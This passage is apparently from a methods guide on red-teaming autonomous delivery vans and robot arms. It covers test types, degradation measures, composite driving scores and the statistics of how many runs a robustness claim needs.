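All of the study's road results come from one car on one street, driven at little more than cycling speed. The camera network had trained on that street, though in a different season and with different parked cars. It may have learned the shape of the three bends, which would make both versions perform better there than on a new street. The retrained network could still outperform the original elsewhere, but nobody has tested that. The team didn't retrain the LiDAR system because it has no neural network.

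### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Component test on recorded data | How much a perturbation changes one module's output, at every severity | Whether the van would crash |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the error leads to a crash in the simulated world, and which module caused it | Whether real sensors, brakes and people behave as they do in the simulator |
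| Hardware test | Whether the software and the perturbation run fast enough on the van's computers | How the van would respond, if the test only replays a recording |
| Road test | What this van did in this place, at this speed | How often it would fail, and what it would do elsewhere |

The time and resources each kind of test takes largely determine how much of it a team can do. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to score a detector on recorded data and three days to test it in the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues made 298 test runs on recorded data and the same number on the car's computers, but only 119 in the road tests of perturbations. Some tests, such as having a pedestrian step out 12 metres ahead of a van with a faulty tracker, are also too dangerous to run on a public street.

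Teams can make simulation more informative by using results from component tests. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of real object detectors and fed its output to a planner. These realistic errors raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. The method avoids simulating camera images, which is slow and often unrealistic, but it can reproduce only the kinds of detector error found in its training data.

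A road test is the only one of the four that includes the real sensors, computers, brakes and street together. Before the team counts a failure against the developer's claim, it has to rule out delays and other faults in its own equipment. A single success proves little, because a van that fails in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of passing any one run.

The team should road-test the perturbations that did the most damage in component tests and simulation, along with a random sample of those that looked harmless. If it road-tests only the worst, it will never find a case like the impulse noise, and it can't estimate how many such cases the component tests and simulation missed.

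## Measuring the loss of performance

After its tests, the red team has to reduce the results to a few numbers that a buyer can compare with the developer's claim. Several reasonable ways of doing this can lead to opposite conclusions about the same van.

### Points, shares and successful attacks

Let P₀ be performance in the nominal condition and P₁ performance under a perturbation, on a scale where higher is better. Then

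absolute loss = P₀ − P₁

relative loss = (P₀ − P₁)/P₀

retained performance = P₁/P₀

If the van completes 90% of its deliveries in the nominal condition and 72% in fog, it loses 18 percentage points, or 20% of its nominal performance, and retains 80%.

Absolute and relative loss can rank two systems differently. In the robot-arm tests by Chen and colleagues, UniVLA's average success rate fell from 79.0% to 39.7% under perturbation, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 92.5% to 48.6%. UniVLA lost fewer percentage points (39.3 compared with 43.9), but it retained a smaller share of its unperturbed success rate (50.2% compared with 52.6%).

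Relative loss also depends on whether the team counts successes or failures. A van that stops for 99% of pedestrians in the dry and 98% in the rain loses only about 1% of its successful stops, but it fails to stop for twice as many people. For rare and serious failures, the team should also report the ratio of the failure rates. This ratio can make a system that already fails often look robust. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, attributes the model OpenEMMA's good result on a relative measure of collisions to its high collision rate without corruption.

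For deliberate attacks, researchers often report the attack success rate. A careful definition is the share of tasks that the system completes without the attack but fails with it. Suppose the van obeys 90 of 100 unaltered stop signs. With a sticker on every sign, it runs 20 of those 90 but obeys 2 of the 10 that it ran before, so it obeys 72 in total. The attack success rate is 20/90, or 22%, while the relative loss is (90 − 72)/90, or 20%, because the two signs that the van obeyed only with the sticker offset part of the loss. Counting every failure under attack, the mistake that inflated the 71.2% reported for hidden stop signs, would give 28%.

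### Performance as severity increases

A single severity gives only one point on a curve. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, measured more of the curve for robot arms. They left the tasks unchanged and altered the robot's hardware in eleven ways, for instance by twisting a camera mount or wearing down the gripper pads, at five severities each. These are the average results for eight models:

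| Severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| Relative loss | | 1.9% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 36.6% | 45.4% |

The area under this curve, divided by its width, is the average success rate over the range of severities. If straight lines connect the points, the two end values count half and the total is divided by five:

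(0.466 + 0.914 + 0.845 + 0.767 + 0.591 + 0.2545)/5 ≈ 0.77

The models thus achieve an average success rate of 77%, which is 82% of their nominal rate. This average depends on the highest perturbation level the team tests. Leaving out level 5 would raise it to 82% without any improvement in the robots.

The team can also report the lowest severity at which the system breaks a requirement. If the limit is a relative loss of 5%, that severity is level 2 here. Cui and colleagues' statistical test gives the same result, with only level 1 within 5% of nominal. A threshold is often more useful to a buyer than an area, because it can become an instruction such as "recalibrate if the camera has turned by more than 2 degrees". The team needs a separate curve for each fault to write such an instruction, because average success at level 3 ranged from 44.8% to 93.1% across the eleven kinds of fault.

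How performance changes as a perturbation gets stronger also matters. Under motion blur, one of Chen and colleagues' models, TBD-VLA, retained about 68% of its success at all three severities. OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% at the mildest, 28.6% at the next and 2.2% at the strongest. Both models exceed a 5% limit on the loss at the mildest severity, but only OpenVLA-OFT gets much worse as the blur increases.

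*VLA-GAUGE* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, shows how much the setting matters. It reports average robustness scores between 30.4 and 90.9 for a single perturbation, random errors in the arm's movements.

### Mean corruption error

If a team averages error rates over several perturbations, fog may contribute far more to the average than a change in brightness, because fog hides more of the scene. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this with the mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors on each perturbation by those of a reference network, AlexNet.

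Let E(c, s) be the tested network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and let E_ref(c, s) be the reference network's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_ref(c, s)

where both sums cover the five severities. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The reference network scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

This measure rewards a network for being accurate in general, even if corruptions hurt it badly. The relative form therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images:

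relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_ref(c, s) − E_ref(clean)]

The brackets are needed because the clean error must be subtracted at every severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without them, but *DFM-X* (2023), a paper on training more robust classifiers, includes them.

Suppose there are only two corruptions, with these error rates averaged over the severities:

| | Clean | Brightness | Fog |
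|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Tested network | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The corruption errors are 30/50 = 60% and 60/80 = 75%, so the mean is 67.5%. The relative corruption errors are 10/10 and 40/40, so their mean is 100%. The tested network makes far fewer mistakes than the reference, but corruption raises its error by the same number of points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real networks. Between AlexNet and the newer ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative corruption error did not really improve.

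In the ordinary form, the weights depend on the reference network's errors. Each point of error counts 1/50 for brightness and 1/80 for fog, so mistakes count more on corruptions where the reference network makes fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline works, even one that is always wrong, which would give every corruption the same weight.

The relative form, however, divides by the reference network's loss of accuracy. A network that is always wrong can't lose accuracy, so using it as the reference would mean dividing by zero. A reference that loses very little accuracy is almost as bad, because it inflates the relative error. If the reference network above lost 1 point under brightness instead of 10, the tested network's relative error for brightness would rise to 1,000% and its mean to 550%.

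A red team could use the van's previous release as the reference. A mean of 80% would then suggest about a fifth fewer failures than in that release, provided the team keeps the old release and runs both versions on the same suite.

### Does the van meet a 5% limit?

Suppose the developer claims that no disturbance inside the operational design domain causes a "degradation" of more than 5%, and the team measures these success rates:

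| Condition | Success rate | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.90 | |
| Light rain | 0.90 | 0% |
| Wet road | 0.90 | 0% |
| Drops on the lens | 0.89 | 1.1% |
| Fog | 0.88 | 2.2% |
| Low sun | 0.73 | 18.9% |

The mean relative loss is 4.4%, which is within the limit, but the worst is 18.9%, nearly four times the limit. Because the claim uses the word "no", the low-sun result alone is enough to refute it. If the developer had claimed only that "degradation is below 5%", it would be unclear whether the limit applied to the mean or to the worst case.

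DARPA's announcement for ANSR sets a 5% target for loss of performance but doesn't specify whether it applies to the mean or the worst case. It also doesn't specify whether the 5% is in percentage points or a share of nominal performance, which matters more when nominal performance is low. If a system recognises 60% of objects in the nominal condition, a limit of 5 percentage points allows a fall to 55%, but a limit of 5% of nominal performance allows a fall only to 57%.

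For a red team, the worst case seems a better measure than the mean, because adding harmless perturbations dilutes the mean. Adding five to the table above would halve the mean loss to 2.2%. The mean also depends on how the team groups the perturbations. Ten of Chen and colleagues' 22 perturbations concern vision and only two concern the robot's surroundings. Their seven models retained 57.8% of nominal success on average if every perturbation counts equally, but 60.1% if every group does. The worst of many noisy measurements, however, usually looks worse than it really is.

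A fleet operator may care less about the worst condition than about the total number of failed deliveries. For that purpose, the team weights each loss L by its expected exposure w, the share of disturbed driving that takes place in that condition:

expected loss = Σ w × L

In a city where disturbed driving consists of 60% light rain, 20% wet road, 12% drops on the lens, 6% fog and 2% low sun, the expected loss is 0.6%. In a sunnier city, where low sun makes up 40%, light rain 30% and the other three 10% each, the expected loss is 7.9%, so the same van would pass in the first city and fail in the second.

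Exposure weights make sense for weather, but not for attacks, because an attacker picks the condition that works best. The weights can also hide a concentrated risk. The average for a whole city may be low even though an operator whose route runs west into the setting sun every evening faces a high risk.

Risk measures from finance offer a compromise between the average and the worst case. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues against both extremes because passengers would not be reassured to hear that a car doesn't crash on average, and a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage". The paper recommends measures such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

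With equal weights for the five conditions in the table, the worst 40% are low sun and fog, so the conditional value at risk is (18.9 + 2.2)/2, or 10.6%. It equals the mean loss when α is 100% and the worst-case loss when α is 20%. The team can also weight the conditions by exposure. In the rainy city, the worst 10% of disturbed driving consists of 2% low sun, 6% fog and 2% drops on the lens, with an average loss of 5.3%. By this measure, the van narrowly fails the limit that it easily met on expected loss.

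The similarly named value at risk is less suitable because it does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. It is the smallest loss that the van exceeds in no more than a share α of cases. With α at 20% and equal weights, it is 2.2%, and it would still be 2.2% if the van failed every delivery in low sun. International banking regulators replaced it with conditional value at risk for market risk.

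### Why the loss alone can mislead

Suppose model A's error rate rises from 24% to 40% under a perturbation, while model B's rises from 40% to 50%. A loses 16 percentage points of accuracy, or 21.1% of its original accuracy, while B loses 10 points, or 16.7%. But A still makes fewer mistakes than B under the perturbation, and its error rate there is the same as B's without the perturbation.

With B as the reference, A's corruption error is 40/50, or 80%, and its relative corruption error is 16/10, or 160%. A buyer who reads only the second number would choose B, the worse model. A report should therefore always give P₀ and P₁ next to the loss.

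When Cui and colleagues twisted and shifted the camera on the robot's wrist, the success rate of a model called Cosmos Policy fell from 97.3% to 88.4%. The success rate of another model, NORA, stayed at 84%, possibly because NORA makes little use of that camera, but it was still lower than Cosmos Policy's.

A loss of zero can also mean that the system ignores the disturbed input. Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position that the robot sends to the model, and the average success rate stayed at 93%. When they completely corrupted this input for OpenVLA-OFT, the model still succeeded in 97% of one group of tasks, apparently because it finds the arm in the camera images. But when they added a 2-centimetre error to the position used by the arm's own controller, success fell from 96% to 47%.

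Chen and colleagues report almost the opposite for the same model. In their tests, OpenVLA-OFT retained only 7% of its nominal success at the strongest setting for missing position data. Different trained versions of the model, or different ways of removing the data, might explain the discrepancy, but neither study establishes the cause. A red team should therefore be careful about relying on either result, and should check directly whether its own robot's model uses position data.

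### Measures for the whole system

**Task success** is the easiest measure to understand, but it treats all successes alike. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to put a bowl on a plate. With the camera at a new angle, the arm dropped the bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which counted as a success.

They therefore also measured how long each successful run took, how far the arm and gripper moved, and the jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). In some cases, two models had similar success rates under the same perturbation but moved the robot quite differently. These measurements cover only successful runs, so they should be reported alongside the success rate. If a perturbation makes the robot fail all the difficult runs, the remaining successful runs could look smoother than those without the perturbation.

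The team should count **collisions** per kilometre rather than per run, because a van that stops after 100 metres has little time to hit anything and would look safe on a per-run count. The per-kilometre rate still doesn't correct for a van having driven only the easy part of the route. The team should also record the speed at impact and what the van hit, since hitting a cyclist is a different kind of failure from scraping a bollard.

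**Route completion** is the share of the route's distance that the vehicle covers. It measures progress without any regard for safety.

**Composite driving scores** combine progress and safety in one number. On the CARLA simulator's public leaderboard, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. In an earlier version, Leaderboard 2.0, the penalties were multiplied together, so each collision with a vehicle cut the score to 60% of its previous value.

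Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this rewarded vehicles for giving up. Suppose the infractions in an average kilometre multiply the score by I, and the vehicle covers a share x of a route of L kilometres. The score is then about

100 × x × I^(Lx)

For small x, the score grows with distance. Later, the accumulated penalties outweigh the extra progress. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best stopping point at

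x = 1/(L × ln(1/I))

The team estimated L = 10.3 and I = 0.43 for its own system, which makes the best x 0.115, so the vehicle should stop after about 1.2 kilometres. When the team made its system stop early, average route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, but the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10.

CARLA changed the penalty in March 2025 because entrants were searching for the best moment to stop. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now

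1/(1 + Σ c × n)

where n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign, for example. If infractions occur at a steady rate, driving further now always raises the score, though sometimes not by much. With a total weight of 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, driving the second half raises the score only from 8.3 to 9.1.

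The new score still trades safety off against progress. A vehicle that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 100 × 1/2 = 50, the same as one that drives perfectly and then stops for good at the halfway point. A red team can use such a score for a quick comparison, but it should always report its components too.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a driving system with corrupted sensors in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. With both camera and LiDAR corrupted, their system covered 86.8% of the route with an average penalty factor of 0.47 (higher is better), while an older system, TransFuser, covered 77.4% with a factor of 0.34. The comparison covers only corrupted drives, so it can't be used to calculate how much performance either system lost.

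*PriorEye* (2026) gives a driving model stored images of the places it passes. It reports that corrupting these images lowered the model's composite score by 19.6%, but by only 6.8% when the model had a second kind of memory. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the second memory helped the model avoid collisions or just make better progress.

**Time to collision** is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A van travelling at 30 km/h towards a parked car 12.5 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The lowest value in each run reveals near misses that a collision count leaves out. Because the calculation holds both road users' speed and direction constant, a van following one metre behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, despite the obvious danger.

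**The signed margin of a formal rule** covers such cases because the team can write the rule it cares about. For "always stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian", the margin is the smallest distance during the run minus 1 metre. A van that passes at 1.4 metres has a margin of +0.4 metres, and one that passes at 0.7 metres has a margin of −0.3 metres. If the typical margin shrinks from 1.2 metres in clear air to 0.1 metres in fog, the van has become less safe, even if it broke the rule in neither condition. The margin measures only what the rule covers, and this rule doesn't require the van to make progress, so a van that never leaves the depot satisfies it.

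### The van that stops whenever it is disturbed

Suppose a developer adds a monitor that stops the van whenever the camera image looks unusual. In fog, the van pulls over within a minute and waits, so it avoids collisions but makes no deliveries. If the red team reports only collisions, the van appears completely robust to fog, but if it reports only deliveries, the van appears no better than one that crashes.

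The team should report two losses. The safety loss is the increase in collisions and other safety violations, and the mission loss is the decrease in completed tasks. The developer's claim should include a limit on each loss, so that no system can pass by sacrificing safety to complete more tasks, or the reverse.

A van that stops at the kerb has failed its delivery, but one that stops on a level crossing has also created a hazard. The team can therefore sort every run into one of three outcomes: the van delivered the parcel without breaking a safety rule, it stopped in a safe place without delivering, or it broke a safety rule, for example by stopping on the level crossing.

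### Brittle system or harder task?

On an icy road, even an excellent driver completes fewer deliveries on time. The team can correct for this with the results of a reference driver, such as the planner that checked the Fail2Drive routes. If H₀ and H₁ are the reference driver's success rates in the nominal and perturbed conditions, then

excess loss = (P₀ − P₁) − (H₀ − H₁)

Suppose the van's success rate falls from 95% to 74% on ice, and a reference planner with perfect perception falls from 98% to 80%. The van loses 21 points and the reference planner loses 18, so only the 3-point difference suggests that the van is unusually brittle. In the Fail2Drive tests, by contrast, PlanT 2.0 lost 27 points on the changed routes and the rule-based reference planner lost about 2, so almost all of PlanT 2.0's loss was due to its own weaknesses and not to harder routes.

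The right reference depends on the perturbation. A planner with perfect perception is a good reference for ice or a blocked lane, which make the driving itself harder. Fog doesn't affect that planner, so the comparison would treat the whole loss as the van's fault. A better reference for fog is a person who drives the simulated van using only its camera images, though a van with radar may have more information than the person.

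The reference can also expose a problem with the score. In tests by Zimmerlin and colleagues, a rule-based planner scored 99 on short routes with one hazard each and 40.2, under the old penalty, on long routes with about 100 hazards each. A learned system that scores badly on the long routes may be brittle, but multiplying the penalties would lower its score a lot even if it were not.

Cui and colleagues used a weaker check. For every altered robot, they confirmed that either a controller given details of the fault or at least one tested model could do the task. This rules out impossible tasks, but it doesn't measure how much harder the possible ones became. A controller given the camera's 25-degree rotation also has an advantage over a model that has to infer it.

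Subtracting the reference driver's loss is only an approximation, because the van and the reference driver may fail on different runs. The team should also report the uncorrected loss, because an operator in an icy city will complete a share of deliveries that is 21 percentage points lower, even if the van is not at fault for all of the drop.

### A report for one van

The table below gives an example report with invented results for 1,000 simulated runs per condition. All the conditions are inside the operational design domain. The developer claims that in each condition the van loses at most 5% of its nominal deliveries and breaks a safety rule in at most 10 runs per 1,000. The reference driver is a person who sees only the van's camera images.

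| Condition | Share of disturbed driving | Delivered | Stopped safely | Broke a safety rule | Mission loss | Person: delivered | Person: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | | 950 | 46 | 4 | | 980 | 3 |
| Rain, 5 mm/h | 65% | 940 | 55 | 5 | 1.1% | 970 | 3 |
| Drops on the lens | 20% | 930 | 65 | 5 | 2.1% | 960 | 4 |
| Fog, 200 m visibility | 5% | 925 | 71 | 4 | 2.6% | 965 | 3 |
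| Fog, 100 m visibility | 4% | 760 | 236 | 4 | 20.0% | 890 | 4 |
| Low sun | 6% | 915 | 45 | 40 | 3.7% | 950 | 7 |

Weighted by exposure, mission loss averages 2.3% and the van breaks a safety rule in 7 of every 1,000 runs. Both averages are within the limits. Mission loss averages 5.9% without weighting and 10.2% over the worst 10% of disturbed driving. But the claim covers each condition separately, and the van fails it twice.

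In fog with 100 metres' visibility, the van fails the delivery requirement. It stops safely in nearly a quarter of the runs and breaks no more safety rules than usual. It starts to fail somewhere between 200 and 100 metres, so the team should test 150 metres next. The van lost 19 points in this fog and the person lost 9, which suggests that about half of the van's loss comes from the task being harder.

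In low sun, the van delivers almost as many parcels as in the nominal condition and stops no more often, but it breaks a safety rule ten times as often. The van broke a rule during 40 runs and the person during only 7, so the sun alone doesn't explain the van's result. A reader who saw only the mission loss would have passed the van in this condition.

The developer could deal with the fog by limiting the domain to visibility above 200 metres, which would lose a few delivery days. Low sun is harder to exclude because it occurs on most clear mornings and evenings, and the van doesn't yet detect when it should stop.

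## How many runs a degradation figure needs

In the example report, the van's mission loss in low sun was 3.7%, which is within the 5% limit. But even with 1,000 runs in each condition, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, so the runs don't yet show that the van meets the limit.

### How far chance can move a success rate

If a van's true success rate p is 90%, the standard error of the measured rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 6.7 percentage points with n = 20 runs, 3 points with 100 and just under 1 point with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

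A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of evaluations. The simplest version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails for small samples. After ten successes in ten runs, it has a width of zero, as if the team knew that the van never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p̂ is the measured rate and z is 1.96, its two ends are

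[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robots automatically, nine successes in ten runs give a confidence interval of 60% to 98% for the success rate, and ten successes give 72% to 100%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, recommends running a task at least 100 times before drawing any conclusion about that task alone.

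A degradation is the difference between two measured rates, so it includes the errors in both. With 100 runs in each condition and a true rate of 90% in both, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3, or 4.2 points. A perturbation with no effect can therefore appear to lower or raise the van's rate by 8 points.

### "No significant drop"

Developers often report that a perturbation caused "no significant drop". This means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a drop as large as the measured one, not that the true drop is small.

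In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that puts a carrot on a plate. The chance of distracting objects on the counter was 20% in the nominal condition and 40% in the perturbed one. The robot succeeded in 68 of 100 nominal trials and 59 of 100 perturbed trials. None of the team's tests found this difference significant, but a 95% interval for it runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 22. The researchers warn against concluding that the distractions did no harm. They calculate that it would take about 500 trials per condition to establish the drop if the true rates were 68% and 59%.

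A developer who wants to report "no significant drop" can run fewer trials. With 20 runs in each condition, even a fall from 18 successes to 14 isn't significant by the usual tests.

### Showing that the loss is below the limit

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts from the assumption that the van's true loss is at least as large as the limit, and the van passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than the standard one.

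Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points. The team accepts a 5% chance of passing a van whose true loss is exactly 5 points. It also wants an 80% chance, called the power, of passing a van that loses nothing and succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions. On a bell curve, these two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/(limit)² = 6.18 × 0.18/0.0025 ≈ 445

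With 445 runs, the standard error of the loss is 2 points. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is 3.3 points (1.645 × 2) above the measured loss, so the van passes only if the measured loss is below about 1.7 points. This means it can fail at most 7 more runs with the perturbation than without it.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the van truly loses 2 points, which is well within the limit, the team needs about 1,340 runs per condition for the same chance of passing. If the van loses nothing but the limit is 2 points, the team needs about 2,780. If the limit is 5% of nominal performance, which is 4.5 points here, the number rises from 445 to well over 500. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore check how many runs are needed to test it.

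### Running each scenario twice

Much of the variation between runs comes from the scenarios, since some crossings are harder than others. The team can remove much of this variation by running every scenario twice, once with the perturbation and once without, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random choices). Chen and colleagues matched their robot-arm trials this way.

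Suppose the pairs of runs turn out as follows:

| | Succeeds with perturbation | Fails with perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without it** | 87% | 3% |
| **Fails without it** | 3% | 7% |

The van still succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions. But only the 6% of pairs with different outcomes affect the uncertainty of the loss, so 0.06 replaces 0.18 in the formula:

n = 6.18 × 0.06/0.0025 ≈ 150 pairs

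The 150 pairs take 300 runs instead of 890. However, the two runs will have different outcomes in only about nine pairs, so the bell curve is a rough approximation. The team should use an exact method for the final test and plan some extra pairs.

Pairing works less well in closed loop, because a small change early in a run can change everything after it. For example, if fog makes the van brake half a second later, the cyclist behind it reacts differently. The simulator then uses its next random number for the cyclist instead of for a pedestrian's speed. From then on, the two runs have little in common. Giving each road user a separate sequence of random numbers helps, but road users still react to the van.

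The same seed doesn't always reproduce the same run. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the CARLA simulator gave noticeably different results from identical starting conditions, especially after collisions or when the computer was under heavy load. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also attributes such differences to rounding errors, image processing and communication delays.

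Estimates of how often this changes the result vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were "flaky", meaning the same test could pass once and fail the next time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites another study, which found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, but a red team should keep them, because a scenario with an unstable outcome may well be one where the van only just avoids a collision.

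To estimate how many runs pairing will save, the team can run the nominal condition twice with the same seeds. If 12% of these pairs have different outcomes, the team will need about 300 pairs, assuming the perturbation doesn't add to the disagreement. If the two runs are independent, 18% of pairs will differ and the formula gives 445 again, so pairing neither reduces nor increases the number of runs needed.

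### What a clean record proves

The van may complete every run without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of this happening in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 runs, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. After 59 clean runs, the team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For smaller rates, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

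A good van can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1%, a fifth of the limit, it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. The team could instead plan for 93 runs and allow one failure, which supports the same claim. But it has to choose this plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans 59 runs, sees one failure and then adds 34 more runs to reach 93. A van with a failure rate of 5% would then have two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing would rise from 4.8% to 7.5%.

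The runs also have to be independent and representative. If the simulator is deterministic, 59 repeats of one scenario with one seed count as a single run. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that trials on real robots can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Fifty-nine deliveries without a failure on one dry afternoon would hardly support a claim about performance in the city beyond that afternoon.

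### The worst of 40 perturbations

Suppose a team tries 40 perturbations with 20 runs each. None of them has any effect, and the van's true success rate is always 90%. For any one perturbation, the chance of 15 or fewer successes is 4.3%. The chance that at least one of the 40 scores 75% or lower is then

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁴⁰ ≈ 83%

The team will probably be able to report a "worst-case loss" of at least 15 points even though the van has no weakness. This is selection bias, which also makes the worst of many deformed objects seem more damaging than it is.

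The best remedy is to measure the worst cases again. The team uses the first 800 runs only to choose, say, the five most harmful perturbations, then tests those five on new scenarios and seeds and reports only the new results. If it combines the old and new runs, some of the bias returns.

If the team has to draw its conclusions from the first round, it can correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 40 tests the threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.125%. If the team knows that the nominal success rate is 90%, a perturbation then counts as harmful only if the van succeeds in 12 or fewer of its 20 runs. This prevents most false alarms but misses many real weaknesses, which is another reason to prefer fresh runs.

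For the developer to claim that the loss is below 5 points under every one of the 40 perturbations, the van has to pass all 40 non-inferiority tests. Each test can keep its 5% error rate, because a van that exceeds the limit under any perturbation would have to pass the test for that perturbation before the false claim was accepted. But if a van that loses nothing has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 40 is about 1 in 7,500. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,260 runs per condition instead of 445.

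These formulas don't apply to runs chosen by an adaptive search. The search steers its runs towards failures, so, as with the hand-picked umbrella collisions, the share that fail isn't a failure rate. Likewise, 59 clean runs from a search don't show that the failure rate is below 5%, unless the team knows how likely the search was to choose each run and corrects for it by importance sampling.

### Fewer trials on real robots

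Hundreds of runs are manageable in a simulator, but someone has to reset a real robot after every trial. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from fewer trials.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) calculates the highest lower limit on a success rate that a given number of trials can support. They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup with nothing else on the table. When they added objects that weren't red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, so its true success rate is at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. When they added another red object, it succeeded in only 4, and the lower limit was 3.5%.

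The researchers' limits are tighter than the standard ones, especially for small samples, though they don't report what share of trials this saves. The method tightens the limits by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so two teams with the same results can report slightly different limits. A red team should draw this number once and record it, because otherwise it could keep redrawing until it got the limit it wanted. The researchers also require a test plan written in advance and conditions that don't drift during the trials, as the light would at sunset. The limit applies only to the environment that the team sampled.

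A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are clear. Repeating an ordinary test after each trial would produce too many false alarms, as does the extension from 59 runs to 93. STEP, a method by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, sets in advance which scores justify stopping after each number of trials, to keep the chance of a false verdict within 5% across all the checks.

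They applied STEP to a robot that cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug, but in only 28% with different ones. They had run 50 trials in each condition, and STEP would have needed only 8 to 13, depending on the maximum number set in advance. Small differences still take a long time to detect, as the carrot test showed.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores, such as the share of subtasks that a robot completes. The evidence that system 1 is better than system 0 starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the team multiplies it by

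1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets before each pair. If system 1 isn't really better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as it does. With a stake of 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and 17 pairs are enough.

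Graded scores can require far fewer trials than counts of successes and failures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures but only 18 from continuous scores. But graded scores don't measure the same thing as a success rate, since a robot can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often.

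Both sequential tests establish which system or condition is better, but neither directly shows that a loss is below a limit. It should be possible to adapt the graded test to show this by treating the perturbed condition as system 1 and adding the limit, 0.05, to each difference in scores.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) improves on the Bonferroni correction for comparisons among many systems. Each comparison starts with a share of the permitted error, and when the data settle one comparison, its share passes to the others. A red team could presumably do the same with perturbations.

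### Adding simulated runs to real ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. Suppose the van completes 85% of 1,000 simulated deliveries in fog. The team repeats 60 of these scenarios, chosen at random, on a real street, and the van's success rate is 6 points lower than in the simulations of the same 60. The team then corrects its estimate from 85% to 79%.

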